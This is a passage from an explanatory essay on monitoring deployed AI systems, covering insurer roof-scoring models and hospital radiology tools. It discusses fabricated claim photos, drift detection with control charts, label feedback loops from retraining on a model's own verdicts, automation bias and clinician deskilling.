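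*Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1* (Rabb, 2026) quotes Nearmap's chief product officer, who warns that even a photograph within the age limit may predate a completed repair. Checking building permits before sending a notice would catch some of these cases, but not repairs that needed no permit.

### Photographs from owners

Owners' photographs are the most obvious response to a bad aerial image, and insurers can also use them to settle claims without a visit. According to the Massachusetts regulator, some insurers carried out virtual inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Colorado's proposed revision adds customers' photographs to its guidance. According to Insurance Business, sharper drone images and regulators' acceptance of them have helped adjusters close hail and wind claims faster.

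An owner's photograph is a new observation from a different camera, often much closer to the roof. But the owner chooses what to photograph and has an interest in the result. An owner appealing a nonrenewal benefits from showing a sound roof, while one filing a claim benefits from showing damage. Owners have always been able to submit an old photograph or one of somebody else's house. Image-generating software now also lets them add hail damage to a picture of their own roof, or remove moss from it, without special skill.

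Georgia's law requires an owner's images to be at least as sharp as the insurer's, unless the commissioner's rules make an exception. This requirement may help an insurer judge the roof's condition, but it does not protect against fabrication, because a fabricated image can be just as sharp.

Insurers might use software that detects fabricated images. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims include a fabricated image, and the detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of genuine claims. It will flag 90 fabricated claims and 198 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags will be false. A flagged photograph is a reason to send an adjuster, but an insurer that denied claims on this evidence alone would repeat the mistake of dropping customers because of a low roof score.

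Comparing the owner's photographs with aerial images from before and after a storm can also expose inconsistencies, as Carrier Management describes. The comparison works best for damage visible from above. An intact roof in an aerial image is not a sign of fraud if the claim is for damaged siding or a broken garage door.

Making photographs harder to fake is safer. An insurer can ask the owner to take them live through its app, which gives instructions only once the session starts, such as to show the house number and then walk to a particular corner of the building. This makes it harder to prepare an image in advance, but it doesn't prove that the storm caused the damage.

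The number of fabricated photographs an insurer catches is a minimum for the number it receives, just as the number of appeals owners win is a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. To estimate how many fabrications it misses, the insurer has to send adjusters to a random sample of the claims it would otherwise pay on photographs alone, including small ones that nobody suspects. The adjusters should arrive before repairs begin, because once a roof has been replaced they can't check whether hail damaged the old one.

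## Noticing decline and avoiding training on the system's own verdicts

Claims and appeals can take months or years to reach an insurer, and in the meantime its roof model may become less accurate even if nobody changes the software. The company that takes the photographs might buy new cameras, or roofers might switch to a different kind of shingle. The insurer can look for early signs of trouble in the data it receives every day, even without knowing the true condition of any roof.

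### Four early signs

| What the operator tracks | A failure it can catch | A failure it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| The incoming images | A new camera makes every roof look darker | Shingles come loose without looking different |
| The share of cases flagged | A broken connection delivers blank images, and flags drop to zero | The model misses 50 more damaged roofs and raises 50 more false alarms |
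| The model's confidence | Blurry images push many scores toward the middle | The model is confident and wrong about a new roofing material |
| Disagreement with other models | An update breaks one of the models | All the models miss the same damage |

These numbers vary from week to week for harmless reasons, so the operator has to decide how large a change to investigate. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts, which factories have long used for this purpose. Suppose a model scores 1,000 roofs a week and normally flags about 100. By chance alone, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 9.5. A simple chart raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from normal, here below 72 or above 128. If the flag rate slips from 10% to 9%, that chart will take about a year, on average,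 to raise an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) detects a decline much faster because it adds up small shortfalls. Each week the operator adds 95 minus the number of flags to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. At a flag rate of 10%, the total usually stays near zero. At 9%, it grows by about five a week and passes an alarm level of 47 after about ten weeks.

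The alarm doesn't show whether the drop occurred because fewer roofs are damaged or because the model is missing more of them. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 sources on monitoring medical AI and called the relation between such indirect signals and actual performance "highly unpredictable". Only nine of the 39 indicated that anyone had tested or used their methods in a clinic.

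A model's confidence can also become misleading while its verdicts remain useful. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that tracked seven acute kidney injury prediction models over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their risk estimates drifted away from the rates at which patients developed the condition. Detecting this drift required comparing the estimates with patient outcomes.

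### When every signal stays the same

Here X is the image and Y is the true condition of the roof. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of images, P(X), changes, for instance because the insurer starts selling policies in a region with more tile roofs. In a *label shift*, the mix of roof conditions, P(Y), changes, perhaps after a hailstorm, but damaged roofs look the same as before. In *concept drift*, P(Y | X) changes, so an image that used to indicate a sound roof now often belongs to a damaged one.

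Concept drift can happen while the mix of images stays the same. Suppose an insurer's model scores 10,000 roofs a year. Between one year and the next, the adhesive on a popular brand of shingle fails early on 600 roofs, but the loose shingles still lie flat.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Roofs flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damaged roofs among those flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Roofs cleared | 9,000 | 9,000 |
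| Damaged roofs among those cleared | 200 | 800 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 96% | 90% |

The photographs look the same as last year's, so the model gives the same scores with the same confidence, and any other model working from those photographs will disagree with it as often as before. The insurer therefore can't detect the change from any statistic calculated from the images alone. Visiting flagged roofs won't help either, because 80% of them are still damaged. To detect the change, the insurer has to visit some of the roofs it cleared.

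Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore want hospitals to test for a change in the data and a loss of accuracy separately. If M₀ is the model's accuracy at launch and M₁ its accuracy now, the second test asks whether

M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. They acknowledge that the true labels this requires are often late, expensive or unavailable.

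### What hospitals do now

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to monitor commercial software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The Stanford team trained five smaller models for the same task and counted how many agreed with the commercial product on each scan. When few agree, a radiologist can look more closely. The method doesn't require access to the product's internal workings, which vendors rarely provide.

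Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 2,919 scans in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. Warnings about doubtful positive verdicts improved accuracy however common bleeding was. Warnings about doubtful negative verdicts helped only modestly when bleeding was common, and when it was rare the false alarms often outweighed the benefit. The method is therefore weakest where a hospital has the fewest other ways to catch a missed bleed. Its errors typically involved very subtle bleeds, or features that closely resembled bleeding, which radiologists also find difficult.

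Another Stanford team trained a model on the hospital's CT scans and radiology reports to find abnormalities that commercial software misses. Carey reports in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* that the model doesn't need a radiology report for each new scan. It could still inherit any blind spots in the reports it learned from.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. Staff check whether each system is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review the measurements, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. Naming a person matters because a control chart is of little use if nobody reads its alarms. Keyes and colleagues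 acknowledge that this much monitoring is costly for hospitals with limited resources.

The most quoted figure on how many AI products have monitoring plans measures only what manufacturers disclosed. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools "include a post-deployment surveillance plan". The figure comes from Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024). *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed the public summaries of 692 devices that the FDA approved between 1995 and 2023, and found that 62 of the summaries (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after launch. A manufacturer could have had a monitoring plan that its summary didn't mention, and a hospital could have monitored the device itself. The share of tools that anyone monitors could be higher or lower than 9%.

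More recent evidence on what happens after approval is also thin. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices, and research on outcomes such as death or readmission for only three.

### Labels from radiologists' reports

Radiologists already write a report on each scan, so a hospital can use a language model to extract the diagnosis from the report and compare it with the AI tool's verdict. The American College of Radiology does this in its Assess-AI registry, and acknowledges that language models can invent findings and be overconfident. Radiology Partners, a large practice, monitors all its AI tools and uses language models to extract findings from reports, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*.

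Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tried the method on 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. Nine language models classified each report by whether its conclusion described bleeding in the brain. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the language models and the AI tool disagreed, and found 236 too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the best language model correctly classified 85% of the reports that described bleeding and 72% of those that didn't. It would probably do better on a random selection, since these reports were mostly difficult ones. A recurring mistake was counting scalp bruising as bleeding inside the skull.

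The choice of language model also affected the AI tool's apparent performance. Flanders and colleagues found that the same verdicts from the tool had a correlation of 0.52 with labels extracted by GPT-4o alone and 0.57 with labels decided by a vote of all nine models. A hospital that changes its language model could mistake this difference for a change in the tool. Flanders and colleagues also didn't record how many scans the tool had failed to process.

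This kind of monitoring detects some failures much sooner than others. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, an abstract on the website of the AI vendor Aidoc, describes 11,999 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The tool and the reports disagreed on 373 scans, and a fall of 2% to 3% in the tool's specificity would have doubled or tripled that number. But because only 1,285 of the patients had clots, a fall of 3 percentage points in sensitivity would have added only about 39 disagreements, a rise of roughly a tenth, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

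Report-based labels also require radiologists to read the scan independently. In Flanders and colleagues' study, radiologists could see the AI tool's result while dictating their reports, which the researchers list as a source of incorporation bias. Suppose 1,000 patients have bleeding in the brain, radiologists confirm every case the tool flags, and the language model reads every report correctly.

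| | At first | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bleeds the tool flags | 900 | 800 |
| Bleeds the tool misses | 100 | 200 |
| Tool's misses that radiologists find | 95 | 50 |
| Bleeds mentioned in reports | 995 | 850 |
| Tool's measured sensitivity | 90% | 94% |
| Tool's true sensitivity | 90% | 80% |

The tool gets worse, but radiologists have started to rely on it and find only a quarter of the bleeds it misses. Its measured sensitivity rises because the bleeds they both miss don't appear in the reports.

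Experienced radiologists follow wrong suggestions too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often doctors are misled in practice.

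A hospital can get radiologists' reports that the AI tool hasn't influenced by running the tool in *silent mode*, in which it analyzes scans but doesn't show anyone the results. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes using silent mode before launch. Hospitals could also use it on a random sample of scans after launch, provided radiologists can read those scans safely enough without the tool. The platform also logs the software version and clinicians' interactions with each result. Analysts could use such a log to help separate reports written before the radiologist opened the AI result from those written afterward.

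### Actions that hide errors

A hospital can misjudge a model even if it records every patient's outcome correctly. Suppose a model predicts which patients are about to have dangerously low blood pressure. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would have an episode without treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 80 of those who would have an episode. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 episodes.

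| | If nobody had intervened | In the hospital's records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Episodes among 100 flagged patients | 80 | 20 |
| Episodes among 900 cleared patients | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

If doctors get better at treating these patients and prevent 75 episodes, the recorded sensitivity falls to 20%, although the model hasn't changed. In the records, a prevented episode looks the same as a false alarm. *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (Ansari et al., 2025) discusses this problem, which could lead a hospital to retire a model that is helping patients.

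*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should treat a deployed prediction as an intervention and measure its effect on decisions and outcomes. A hospital could introduce the alerts on randomly chosen wards first and compare the number of episodes there with the number on the other wards. This would show whether the alerts help, but not which alerts were false.

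Inspection is easier when the problem already exists at the time of the verdict. A railroad crew can measure the gap between the rails before repairing them, and a pathologist can examine a mole after a surgeon removes it.

Refusing a case creates a different gap, known as the *selective-labels problem*. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied it in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. Judges may also react to something that isn't in the file, so released defendants can differ from detained ones whose files look the same.

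A solution called *contraction* uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70.

1. The analyst takes the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known.
2. The software ranks them by risk, and the analyst removes the 20 it considers riskiest.
3. The analyst counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to appear, and compares this with the strict judge's 70.

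If fewer of the 70 defendants chosen by the software failed to appear, the software chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison works only if the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random.

An insurer could do the same with its underwriters if some were more lenient than others. But if one model with one cutoff decides every renewal, there is no such variation to learn from, and the insurer would have to create it by renewing a small random share of the policies it would otherwise drop.

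### Retraining on past verdicts

Developers often respond to decline by retraining the model on recent cases. If nobody visited the roofs the model cleared, the simplest way to label them is to assume the model was right and record them as sound.

Suppose 1,000 roofs are damaged each year. Inspectors labeled the first model's training data on site, and that model misses 10% of damaged roofs. Each year the insurer visits every flagged roof and corrects any false alarms, but it labels every cleared roof "sound" without a visit. It then trains a new model on that year's labels alone. Assume each new model finds 90% of the kinds of damage labeled as damage in its training data, and none of the kinds labeled "sound".

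| Model | Damaged roofs labeled correctly in training data | Damaged roofs it flags | Damaged roofs it misses | Sensitivity measured against the insurer's labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| First retraining | 900 | 810 | 190 | 90% |
| Second retraining | 810 | 729 | 271 | 90% |
| Third retraining | 729 | 656 | 344 | 90% |

After three rounds, the miss rate has risen from 10% to 34%. The insurer doesn't notice because it tests each new model on cases labeled the same way as the training data, and each one finds 90% of the roofs labeled as damaged. The number of flags falls, but the insurer could conclude that its customers are taking better care of their roofs.

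These assumptions are pessimistic. If the wrong labels are scattered among similar roofs that have correct labels, they may have less effect on the new model. If each new model recovers half of the damage its predecessor missed, the miss rate rises from 10% to 14%, 15.6% and 16.2%, and never exceeds 17%. Retraining does the most harm when the misses are concentrated in one kind of damage, because the training data then contain no correct examples of it.

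*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar loop in simulations with medical data, in which models were repeatedly updated with new patient records. When doctors accepted all the model's labels, its false positive rate rose with each update. In the roof example, by contrast, the visits correct false alarms, so only misses accumulate.

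In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid and colleagues used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on models' predictions of death or kidney injury. After a single retraining on outcomes changed by treatment, the models' specificity fell by 9% to 39%. These results come from simulations, and the size of the loss depends on how doctors respond and how well the treatments work.

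Updating a model continuously can make the problem harder to see. Dolin and colleagues warn that, without an external test, frequent updates can follow random fluctuations and reduce accuracy without anyone noticing. Guan and colleagues add that a model may forget rare conditions it once recognized.

### Recording where labels come from

An insurer can break the loop by recording the source of every label and treating an unchecked roof as "unknown".

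| Source of the label | Use for training | Use for testing |
|---|---|---|
| A visit to a randomly chosen roof | Yes, unless reserved for testing | Yes |
| A visit prompted by a flag | Yes | For false alarms only |
| A person reading the same photograph | Yes, with the source marked | For misreadings of the photograph only |
| The model's own verdict | No | No |

The record should also include the date, the software version, and whether the person who supplied the label had already seen the verdict. If the insurer trains only on checked roofs, it will have few examples of ordinary sound ones, so it also has to use some of the random visits for training data.

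Developers should never train on the reserved test set, and every label in it should come from a site visit. With about 200 damaged roofs in the set, the insurer could usually tell a miss rate of 19% from one of 10%, and so catch the problem after the first retraining. If a tenth of its roofs are damaged, finding 200 damaged ones takes about 2,000 random visits. The insurer also has to replace part of the set every year, because labels from before the adhesive failed can't show that the model now misses loose shingles. Repeatedly choosing among new models by their scores on the same set also makes those scores too optimistic.

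Keeping older on-site labels in the training data also helps. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained text and image generators on the output of earlier versions. The generators deteriorated when this output replaced the original data, but not when it was added to it. This supports keeping the old labels but doesn't justify trusting unchecked verdicts, because generating images is a different task from judging them, and old labels can't correct new "sound" labels that are wrong.

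Tools for recording a label's source exist, but there is little evidence about how they work in daily use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such tools and related safeguards. Many of the studies described designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions.

### Whether people can still check

All these checks rely on people who can recognize a problem without the software's help. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centers in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI to highlight possible growths. After that,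 the examination date determined whether doctors used the AI.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterward (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

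The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may search less carefully. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Doctors working with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. If AI helps at all, this lower rate could be because something else changed or because the doctors' own performance slipped by more than the AI could make up for.

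Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have concentrated less when the AI was off, a habit they could reverse more easily than a loss of skill. Either way, more adenomas would go unnoticed. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them examine similar patients without it.

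Dermatologists at hospitals that use autonomous discharge could face a related problem, because they will see fewer of the harmless lesions they must distinguish from early melanomas. No comparable study seems to have measured this. Hospitals could regularly give these dermatologists a set of photographs with known diagnoses, including lesions that the software cleared, and record their answers before showing them the software's verdict. This testing would have to start before the software takes over, to provide a baseline for later scores.
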